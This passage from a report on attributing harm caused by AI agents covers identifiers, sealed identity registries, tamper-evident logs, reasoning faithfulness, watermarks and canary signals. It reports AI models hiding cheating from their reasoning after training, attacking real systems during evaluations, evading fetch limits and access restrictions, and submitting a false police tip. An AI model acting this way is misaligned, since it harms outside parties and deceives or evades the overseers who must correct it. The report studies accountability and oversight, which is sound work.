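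Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to make thick identity practical. Humans own it and AIs run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits, and an action legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital credentials. A public register of owners provides thin identity. They expect thick identity to emerge without further help. Because every goal takes money and computing power, they expect an AI manager to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own, and A-corps whose managers choose badly to run out of resources.

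Some legal scholars, such as Jack Balkin, reject the premise because they think the law's key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues answer the related charge of anthropomorphism by saying they mean only that agents behave as if they had goals. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain how to observe those goals. They concede that two instances might behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet read a goal reliably from a model's internals. A register of A-corps would show which agents share credentials and a bank balance. The claim that these agents would also share a goal is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet.

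Another objection to the remedy is that an A-corp would give a deceptive AI resources it might otherwise have struggled to collect, though Arbel and colleagues reply that legal authorities could at least see and confiscate them. They also favour limited liability for owners, so a victim could often recover no more than the A-corp held. For now, courts can impose liability only on people and existing legal entities, and an overseer first needs thin identity.

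### How an identifier works

Suppose a bookshop deploys an agent to order stock from wholesalers' websites. An identifier for the agent would work in five steps:

1. Issue. The shop's software generates two linked keys. The agent keeps the private key secret, and an issuer records the public key next to a unique identifier.
2. Binding. The issuer checks the shop's legal identity, for example in a company register, and records that the shop runs the agent with that public key.
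3. Signature. When the agent places an order, its software combines the private key with chosen parts of the request, m, to produce a signature: s = Sign(private key, m).
4. Verification. The wholesaler looks up the public key and computes Verify(public key, m, s). The result is "valid" only if the matching private key produced s and nobody has altered m since. The wholesaler also checks that the key is still in force.
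5. Revocation. If a thief copies the private key or the shop retires the agent, the issuer marks the key as invalid. Wholesalers then reject its signatures, but only once they have checked the updated record.

The signature proves only that somebody with the private key approved m. If m includes the wholesaler's address and the time but not the order itself, the shop could later dispute how many books the agent ordered.

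Web Bot Auth applies this method to web traffic. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, describes it as an emerging mechanism that lets bots sign part of each request. These signatures are harder to fake than older forms of self-identification, such as publishing a bot's name and network addresses. The underlying method for signing web requests is a published internet standard, but the rest of Web Bot Auth is recent. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites set terms for agents, cites a first working-group draft of the protocol from September 2026 and a separate draft from June for a registry of signing agents.

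*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that agents identify themselves without signatures, by adding a few lines to each request. These lines give the agent system, the user it represents and a token that links it to the user's existing credentials. In the paper's example, the system is "claude/sonnet-4" and the user is anonymous. Anyone could type those two lines, and many operators might use the same model, so only the token could tie the request to a particular person.

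A signature also identifies only the key's holder. If a provider signs all its customers' traffic with one company key, the wholesaler learns which company to ask but not which account placed the order. Arbel and colleagues describe a finer-grained arrangement, in which an agent with a master key issues a limited token to each sub-agent. One sub-agent might be allowed only to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. An investigator could then trace a purchase from the token through each delegation to the master key and its owner.

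Chan and colleagues distinguish identity binding, agent IDs and certification within such a system. Identity binding means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, as in step 2. An agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for an instance, but it can also hold other information, including certificates. Certification means making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy its user has given it, or how it handles sensitive data. A reliable certificate could help an investigator rule out suspects. For example, an agent with no tool for publishing text couldn't have posted the battery report itself.

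But a certificate's reliability depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. According to research they cite, sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certificate's claims about behaviour may also become outdated as the agent continues working.

### Open names and sealed names

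An agent can be bound to a person without revealing that person's name to everyone the agent deals with. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and they suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names. Internet service providers already play this role when police ask who was using a connection.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that seals the operator's name by dividing the record between two agencies. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from real use. They come from the organisations that built and run the system, and the first author has a commercial interest in it.

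To register an agent, a person first goes through an identity check, including a face scan, at a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name, to the State Information Center, a government institute. The institute then links that number to the agent's public key and issues the agent a credential. When the agent calls a website that requires accountability, it uses the credential to generate a new proof that some verified person registered it. The website checks and records the proof. If the institute revokes the credential, the agent's next call to such a website fails.

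Neither agency can therefore link an agent to a person by itself, because the ministry can match the reference number only to a person and the centre can match it only to an agent. To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the centre to give up the number and then compel the ministry to name the person. A thief who broke into just one agency could not make the link either.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is institutional, not mathematical. Both agencies belong to the same state, which can lawfully compel both. They also say that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate to reveal a name would better resist abuse. No single body can currently combine the two agencies' logs, so nobody can audit a complete trace from agent to person.

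Open disclosure is better for the people an agent deals with. A fraud victim could look up the operator and sue, and a platform could ban someone who kept deploying harmful agents. Under the sealed scheme, the victim has to persuade the authorities to start a trace, and a banned operator can return with a newly registered agent. Authorised government agencies can ask the centre to block all of a person's agents, but He and colleagues say the rules for appeals are unsettled. The advantage of the sealed scheme is that websites have no operators' names to leak or sell. He and colleagues suggest choosing between the schemes based on whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to the operator, and they advise against sealed schemes wherever courts can't credibly restrain the tracing authority. They decline to say whether China meets that condition, though the case for their system depends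 on it.

The design also affects which agent an investigator can find. He and colleagues list as a limitation that sub-agents connecting through the same software as their parent use the parent's keys, so an investigator can trace an action to the whole cluster but not to the sub-agent that took it. They also say an agent could be required to prove its identity once a session, at every call, or with every message. More frequent proofs let investigators attribute more actions, but they also give each website a fuller history of what the agent has done there.

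### Agents that don't identify themselves

The share of agent traffic that carries an identifier is hard to measure because agents that don't declare themselves are the hardest to count. *FP-Agent* reports that many browsing agents run on ordinary Chromium-based browsers and send the same generic description as a person's browser. Their network addresses don't reveal them as agents either, and some don't identify themselves at all. Suppose a shop counts 20,000 signed agent visits and detects another 30,000 unsigned ones. It would calculate that 40% of agent visits are signed, but if it mistook a further 50,000 agent visits for human ones, the true share would be 20%.

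Companies that sell bot detection publish much of the available data on automated traffic. *terms.txt*, for example, cites reports by Cloudflare and by Thales. These companies can count only the bots their products recognise, and they have a commercial reason to present undeclared bots as a serious problem. Academic work on recognising agents from their technical traces and behaviour, such as *FP-Agent* and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), could eventually provide a more independent count.

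A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows why it matters whose name an identifier would carry. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for a user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's computer and behaves like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go. The browser then requests the pages from Amazon from the shopper's computer.

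Amazon told Perplexity to stop its AI agents from accessing Amazon's systems, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a district judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and barred the agents from those systems on 9 March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order. It reasoned that these laws apply to persons, that Perplexity's agent is a tool, and that the shopper was the person who accessed Amazon's computers.

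Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is now back in the district court. Amazon has amended its complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling relied on the premise that those servers only exchange screenshots and instructions with the shopper's computer, so evidence that they contacted Amazon directly could change the result. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

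The ruling covers access under two statutes at a preliminary stage, and Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. But it shows that the law may attribute an agent's act to someone other than the company behind the agent. An identifier for Comet's assistant that named only Perplexity would have left out the shopper, whom the court treated as the one accessing the site. A useful identifier would need separate entries for the developer and the user.

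### Missing, stolen and borrowed identities

Most identifier schemes are voluntary, including the Chinese one under current law, and operators with a lot to hide have the least reason to join. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to demand identifiers from agents they trade with, but point out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to ask for one. Some businesses would also prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to carry credentials, and to require businesses to check them, much as banks must check their customers.

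Even a legal duty to use identifiers would be hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, because no provider is involved who could require one. A website could block all unsigned requests, but people's browsers don't normally sign requests either, so it would block its human customers too. Because unsigned requests are normal, a missing signature is weak evidence that an agent's operator has something to hide. Finding the account behind an unsigned agent requires other methods.

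A valid signature can also mislead. If a thief copies the bookshop agent's key on Monday and the shop doesn't notice until Thursday, the thief's orders and the shop's orders will carry equally valid signatures, and only other evidence can tell them apart. The issuer can revoke the key on Thursday, but that doesn't show who placed the earlier orders.

One operator can also use many names. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with software and creating many fake accounts to stream it. Checking legal identities makes this harder, but He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. In their system, a person passes the identity check once and can then register any number of agents. An instigator could pay that person to register them, and a lawful trace would correctly identify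 the person who registered the agents, even though that person had little to do with the harm. If the operator of the thirty agents flooding the hospital had hired thirty such people, an overseer who trusted the register would assign each person a degree of responsibility of 1/20 and the operator none.

An identifier covers an agent's action but not the action's effects. Identifiers on trading orders have the same limit. He et al. acknowledge that harms outside the signed interactions need conventional evidence. A signature on the false report about the battery maker could show which key was used to publish it and when, but not whether the traders who sold that morning had read it.

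## Action logs and how far they can be trusted

An overseer who has identified an agent still needs to know what it did and on whose instructions. The main evidence for this is the action log, a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.

### What a log has to contain

A log needs at least five things to connect an action with what led to it: the input the agent saw, the tool call it made, the result, the authority it acted under, and the identifier of the task behind the call. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outsider. The input may show that the agent had just read a web page containing hidden instructions to send the list. The tool call contains the recipient and the text. The result shows whether the email went out or bounced. The authority might be a standing permission or a manager's approval of this email. The task identifier links the email to the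 original request, which may be days old.

Recording more events does not make up for a missing field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this point. If checking a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a company may require approval for every email to an outsider. If its log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone approved a particular email, however many entries it contains.

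Logs need to include failed attempts too. In an example from the same paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was doing routine work or getting around a rule.

The table compares which of these items the provider, the operator and the affected service can record.

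| | Provider's log | Operator's log | Affected service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the agent saw | Yes, for every model call | Yes, if the operator's software keeps it | No |
| Tool call | The call the model asked for, but not whether the software made it | Yes | The request as it arrived |
| Result | Only what the software passes back to the model | Yes | Its own reply and any change to its own data |
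| Authority | The account that paid for the model call | Permissions and approvals, if kept | The credential that came with the request |
| Task identifier | Only if the operator sends one | Yes, if the software assigns one | Only if the request carries one |

The operator's log is the most complete, but an operator under investigation may have altered it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that users, agents and services each record their own part. Every request would carry a shared trace identifier so that an auditor could later join the records. Separate entries would record who delegated what authority to whom, and how an agent's permissions changed during the task. The service would record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported sending.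 The scheme works only if every participant passes the identifier on, and an operator with something to hide could drop it.

### Measuring a broken chain

Nian and colleagues give an example of what can happen when records aren't linked. Agent A delegates a task to agent B. B uses a third-party skill (an add-on that extends what an agent can do) to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not A's delegation or that the skill was chosen during the run, so an investigator would find B and might well look no further.

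The paper offers two measures of this problem. Each relevant step has a true responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried out the step back to the person or organisation that started the work. For step i, let dᵢ be the length of the true chain and rᵢ the length of the unbroken part that the log allows an investigator to recover, starting from the executor. For n steps:

- Attribution completeness = (number of steps for which rᵢ = dᵢ) / n
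- Attribution chain depth = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here is a short trace based on the example, leaving out the skill for simplicity:

| Step | True chain | Chain in the log | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads the customer list | A, user | A, user | 2 of 2 |
| A delegates a lookup to B | A, user | Nothing | 0 of 2 |
| B calls the outside service | B, A, user | B | 1 of 3 |
| B saves the returned data | B, A, user | B | 1 of 3 |

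The log contains a full chain for one step in four, so attribution completeness is 25%. Chain depth is (2 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, while the true chains average 2.5 in length.

If the operator starts logging delegations, completeness rises to 50% and depth to 1.5, but B's two steps can still be traced only to B because B's entries don't refer to the delegation. If those entries also include the delegation's identifier, completeness reaches 100% and depth 2.5. In this trace, adding the identifier therefore improves both measures twice as much as logging the delegation.

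The measures count only an unbroken chain from the executor, so an entry that names B and the user but not A scores no better than one that names B alone. Yet the user's name could be the most valuable item in the log for an overseer trying to find out who ran the agent.

The measures also require knowing the true chain, which an investigator lacks. Someone with only B's entries might assume that B started the work itself, and the entries would then seem complete. The measures are therefore better suited to testing a logging system on runs whose structure the tester already knows than to grading a log after an incident.

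### Making changes detectable

Even a log with every field is poor evidence if its owner can secretly edit it. Tamper-evident logs let others detect edits, though they don't prevent them. Most combine four techniques.

**Hash chains.** A hash function turns any text into a short string, called its hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash should be infeasible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

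hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody alters entry 3, h₃ changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches their copy. But if nobody outside kept a copy, the log's owner can alter entry 3, recompute the hashes from h₃ onward, and present a chain that looks valid.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without working through the whole log, as a simple chain requires. The entries are hashed, then those hashes are hashed in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, an operator can prove that entry 3 belongs to the log by supplying three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines these with entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes.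 The auditor also doesn't have to read the other entries, which may contain private data.

The logging software can sign each entry, or each root, with a private key, just as an agent signs a request. An intruder without the key then cannot forge entries, but the key's owner still can, and could also rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

To make later changes to the log detectable, the operator regularly sends the latest root to a witness, an independent organisation that stores it with the time of receipt. Suppose the agent in the battery-maker example publishes its false report at 9:20 and the witness receives a root at 10:00. The operator has 40 minutes to rewrite the entry undetected. After 10:00, any rewritten version will conflict with the root the witness holds. If the witness publishes all the roots it receives, the operator also can't show one history to a regulator and another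 to a court.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log as the witness. It issues a receipt for each record, which shows that the record existed in that form when the transparency log registered it. They pair this with attestation, which is evidence about the software environment that produced the record and can help an auditor establish that nobody had modified the logging program.

Nian and colleagues rank logs on a scale from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. The scale has no level for outside witnesses, so a log that its owner could rewrite and sign again can still get the top grade. Only two of the approaches they survey offer any cryptographic protection or other evidence of tampering.

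Speed is a weak reason to leave it out. The paper reports tests of Aegis, a tool developed by some of the same researchers, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The tests did not cover the cost of storing the records. But Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of delegation behind the call. In the example above, its record of B's call would be well protected but would contain little about A.

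### What a protected log can leave out

A log with all four protections proves that nobody has changed an entry since the witness received the root, that the entries were recorded in a particular order, and that the holder of a particular key signed them. It does not prove that the entries are true. If an agent deletes several files and reports that it deleted none, the system will preserve the false report unchanged. This is a practical worry, since the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face involved falsified transcripts. It also matters for Audita, the system that Du and Chen propose for finding the agent at fault, because Audita relies on signed records.

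A protected log may still be incomplete. Removing an entry later breaks the chain, but the chain stays intact if an action was never logged. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own measures, which can't by themselves distinguish a stage that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each stage. That would help with crashes and careless programming, but a dishonest operator could leave out the markers too.

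A record kept by somebody else is a better check. If a payment service received ten requests with an agent's credential and the operator's log lists nine, the log is missing one, however good the operator's signatures are. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want auditing to be separate from the agent because, they say, a record that an agent keeps of itself cannot settle a dispute with a third party without further support. However, comparing logs can't reveal an action that touched only the operator's computers.

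### Written reasoning as evidence of why an agent acted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include it. This reasoning is the closest thing in the log to a statement of motive. In a case like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, investigators would like to use it to tell whether the agent followed its operator's plan or made up its own.

Researchers test whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An investigator who relied on the reasoning alone would usually have missed the hint's influence.

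METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests later in 2025 and reported them in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. This suggests that written reasoning is more reliable evidence of how an agent carried out a complex plan than of what influenced a simple choice. An attack on a network takes many steps, so the reasoning behind it should be more informative than the reasoning behind a single word in a post.

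Training can also make reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour unless the overseer knows how the provider trained the model. A written plan to do harm is stronger evidence, because a model has less obvious reason to invent one.

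An investigator with access to the model can test a stated reason by changing the facts behind it and running the agent again. Anthropic did this after several of its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was not simulated, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. Its belief that it was in a simulation was therefore probably not what decided whether it attacked. The test isn't conclusive, because the edit made a simulation less plausible without ruling it out.

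### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious incidents on real websites. They fall into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms that it should not have submitted.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
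- It used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

The last group shows why a log should include results as well as calls. A log of only the requested addresses would list the link shortener but not the page Claude reached. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal and has notified the government agencies involved. It withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its account against the websites' own logs.

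One recipient, the Philadelphia police, has spoken publicly. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent them the false murder tip on 18 July, when Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on the police's site for tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that they learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent.

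Anthropic was both the provider and the operator, and it could later give the date, the model and the task, so missing records do not seem to explain the delay. It was harder to know what to look for among so many transcripts. Anthropic's first search that summer covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations that it believed had involved internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this search missed a separate batch of affected transcripts. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts.

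The Philadelphia test was not a cybersecurity evaluation, so the first search would have missed it. Anthropic's new automated checks might also have missed it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Claude needed internet access for the Philadelphia task, and filling in a public form is not an escape. To catch it, a monitor would have had to detect that the form went to real people and that its contents were invented.

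After Anthropic alerted them, the police found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded to the department. They could have read the text earlier, but an invented tip from an AI model looks much like one from a human hoaxer or a spam program. A signed request could have pointed them to Anthropic, if the site had checked signatures. Since no investigator received the tip, it can't have affected the murder investigation. Only the police could establish that, but they needed Anthropic to identify the model that had written the tip.

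### How long logs must last

The tip was discovered while both records still existed. Anthropic's wider search uncovered a cybersecurity incident from January 2026, which the company disclosed in September, more than seven months later. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of the incident left to search.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's "provider" and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, even if another company hosts the model. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated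 products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act will leave large gaps even then. An agent doesn't count as high-risk merely because it acts on its own, so the duties would probably not cover an agent that posts market news or fills in web forms. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it lists specific fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require a record of which agent delegated a task to which.

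Privacy law can conflict with keeping detailed logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A full agent log may contain emails and files about people who have never heard of the operator. Nian and colleagues recognise the conflict and suggest remedies such as redaction and restricted access, but they do not establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

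One partial solution is for the operator to put only a hash of each message in the protected log and store the message elsewhere. The operator can then delete the message and still show that the log is intact. If the recipient has kept a copy, an auditor can check it against the hash. The operator should add a random value to each message before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could uncover short entries, such as names, by hashing likely guesses. If every copy of the message is gone, the hash proves only that some message existed.

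Some providers offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which they don't store prompts or outputs after returning an answer, apart from limited exceptions. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, but so do operators who expect an investigation and want to leave less evidence. The provider may still know which account made a call and when, but not what the agent read or wrote. The operator's log may then be the only evidence of that.

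## Tracing content and conversations back to a model or an account

A provider can use its logs to identify the account behind a model call, but only if it knows which call to look for. Someone who has only the false report about the battery maker can't tell the provider which call that was, and may not even know which provider to ask. They lack provenance, which is evidence of where a piece of content or an action came from and what it passed through.

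A provider can mark what an agent produces, and anyone who later finds the content can check for the mark, which usually identifies a model or a tool. If an investigator can still reach the agent, they can put a distinctive signal in what it reads. The provider can then search its logs for that signal, which can identify the account.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Suppose the agent that wrote the false report also generates a fake photograph of inspectors sealing the plant's gate. If the image generator follows the standard, the process runs as follows:

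1. The generator writes statements about the image, such as when it was made and that AI made it.
2. It computes a hash of the image and adds this to the statements.
3. It signs the whole record with a private key that belongs to the software.
4. It embeds the signed record, called a Content Credential, in the image file.
5. A newspaper's software later recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

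If anyone has changed a single pixel without updating the record, the hashes won't match. The list of trusted signers works through certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for who holds a key. Any certificate authority that meets the coalition's requirements can join, according to a white paper by C2PA (2025).

Like a protected log, a valid credential doesn't prove that the content is true, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. A camera could sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. The record can also have gaps. If someone crops the image with software that ignores the standard, the credential won't record the crop.

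People can also remove the metadata altogether, which is a bigger problem. C2PA addresses this by storing a copy of the credential online and linking it to the image through an invisible watermark or a compact description of the image's content. Software can then find the credential even if the file has lost it. But you can infer little from a missing credential, because adding one is optional. Much of what agents publish is also plain text typed into a web form, where there is no file to carry the metadata.

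### Statistical watermarks

A watermark for text has to be in the words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chocron and colleagues describe the dominant method, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list at each step and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green token. Typically, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine the division, so the lists keep changing and readers see nothing unusual. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

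If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, then unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. A detector compares this with the number it finds, G:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which is how much the count typically varies by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token post would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A post with 140 has z = 40/7.07, or 5.66. The table shows how the evidence weakens when editing lowers the share of green tokens or the post is short.

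| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 (70%) | 5.66 | About 1 in 130 million |
| 200 tokens, heavily edited | 120 (60%) | 2.83 | About 1 in 350 |
| 20 tokens, unedited | 14 (70%) | 1.79 | About 1 in 17 |

One chance in 350 may sound like strong evidence, but a platform that applied this threshold to a million posts by people would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of them. It could raise the threshold, but it would then miss the edited text. (Estimating the share of AI text in a whole population of posts is more forgiving, since it doesn't require a verdict on each one.)

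According to Chocron and colleagues' summary of earlier tests, these watermarks survive light editing but not paraphrasing. Newer methods mark the choice of meaning rather than tokens, which makes them more robust to changes of wording. All of these methods depend on whoever runs the model to apply the watermark, and someone running a downloaded model can usually leave it out.

### Model fingerprints

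A model fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes one model from others. Some developers train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, so that they can recognise it later even if someone else is running it. Other methods need no preparation. They send a chatbot a set of chosen questions and compare the answers with those of known models. (This differs from the "fingerprint" of an image, which is a compact description used to look up a file.)

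An overseer can use a fingerprint to work out which provider to approach. But agents may refuse to answer test questions, and their answers reflect the operator's instructions as well as the model. Even a perfect result would narrow the search only to the model's users, which could be 200,000 accounts on the day in question.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those that were already on the market. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

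The Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, no current technique meets all four criteria. A voluntary code of practice therefore combines several layers of marking, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Signatories commit to using both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and may also keep a registry of their outputs. They agree not to strip existing marks from content their systems transform. A fact-checker currently has to try each company's detector in turn, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

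By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google has also developed its own watermark, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google works with. These lists show who has promised to mark content, but not how much of the content online has a mark that still works.

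The more important gap for AI agents is in what the duty covers. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that an agent's text, images, audio and video need a mark if people will perceive them. The duty does not cover web requests, browser actions, intermediate reasoning, source code, or messages that only other agents will process.

In the battery-maker example, the duty would apply to the false report, but not to the message in which a sub-agent invented the plant closure or to the trading agents' orders to sell the shares. It also would not apply to code that an agent wrote to break into a network. These limits make sense because the duty is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, but they mean that many harmful actions will leave no mark.

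### Why a mark rarely leads to an account

Even a mark that survives intact usually doesn't identify the person an investigator is looking for. In the C2PA system, the company that makes the software or hardware issues the signature, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024) by CAWG, a working group on statements by content creators. So the credential in the fake photograph would name the image generator but not the customer who used it. The core standard deliberately leaves out the identities of people and organisations, partly to protect privacy. CAWG has designed an optional extension that lets people add their own identity, but someone spreading false reports has no reason to use it. The EU code also encourages signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata.

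Watermarks have the same limitation if a provider uses one key for all its customers. Chocron and colleagues conclude that a watermark can at best prove which model produced a text, which is true of the methods they survey. A provider could instead give each account its own key. It would then have to test a post against every key to identify the author, and each test could produce a false match. With a million accounts, the expected number of false matches is about 0.008 for an unedited 200-token post and nearly 3,000 for the heavily edited post in the table.

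A registry of outputs might also help trace content to an account. If the battery report is 300 words long and the provider still has the model's output, a search for a distinctive sentence might find the call that produced it. Chocron and colleagues argue that the signal has to come from the investigator, which seems too strong for cases like this. But a trading order or a web request may contain no distinctive text to search for, and the agent's software may have reworded the model's text before publishing it. The provider would also have to distinguish the account that generated the report from the accounts of people who pasted it into a chatbot to ask whether it was true.

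### Placing a signal in what an agent reads

*Who Owns This Agent?*, which Chocron and colleagues first posted in May 2026, proposes that investigators supply the distinctive text themselves, using a signal called a canary. In the simplest case, the canary is a string such as "RMA-7T4Q19", presented as a reference number in a message to the agent. The agent's software passes the message to the model, so the string appears in the provider's log next to an account.

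The full procedure has six steps:

1. An authorised overseer, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, draws up a pool of signals that would look normal in the setting. It secretly picks some of them at random.
2. The overseer places these signals in something the agent will read. It may reply to the agent directly, or put them in a file or web page that the agent is likely to visit.
3. It notes when the agent reads them. A file or page can be set up to send an alert when something opens it.
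4. The overseer sends the signals and a narrow time window to the provider, or to several providers if it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
5. The provider searches the inputs of every session active in that window. A session becomes a candidate if it contains at least a chosen number of the signals.
6. The provider ranks the candidates and has its staff review them. It can then warn or suspend an account, or disclose the account holder's details if the law requires it.

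The procedure is meant to close the observability gap that Hugging Face faced during the July 2026 intrusion.

Finding the right place for a signal is easy if the agent accepts messages. Otherwise the overseer has to predict where the agent will go next. Chocron and colleagues distinguish agents that keep returning to one place, agents that follow a predictable sequence (such as a company's staff list), and agents that only favour a certain type of target. They acknowledge that they haven't fully tested placing signals in advance this way.

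### Exact strings and combinations of meaning

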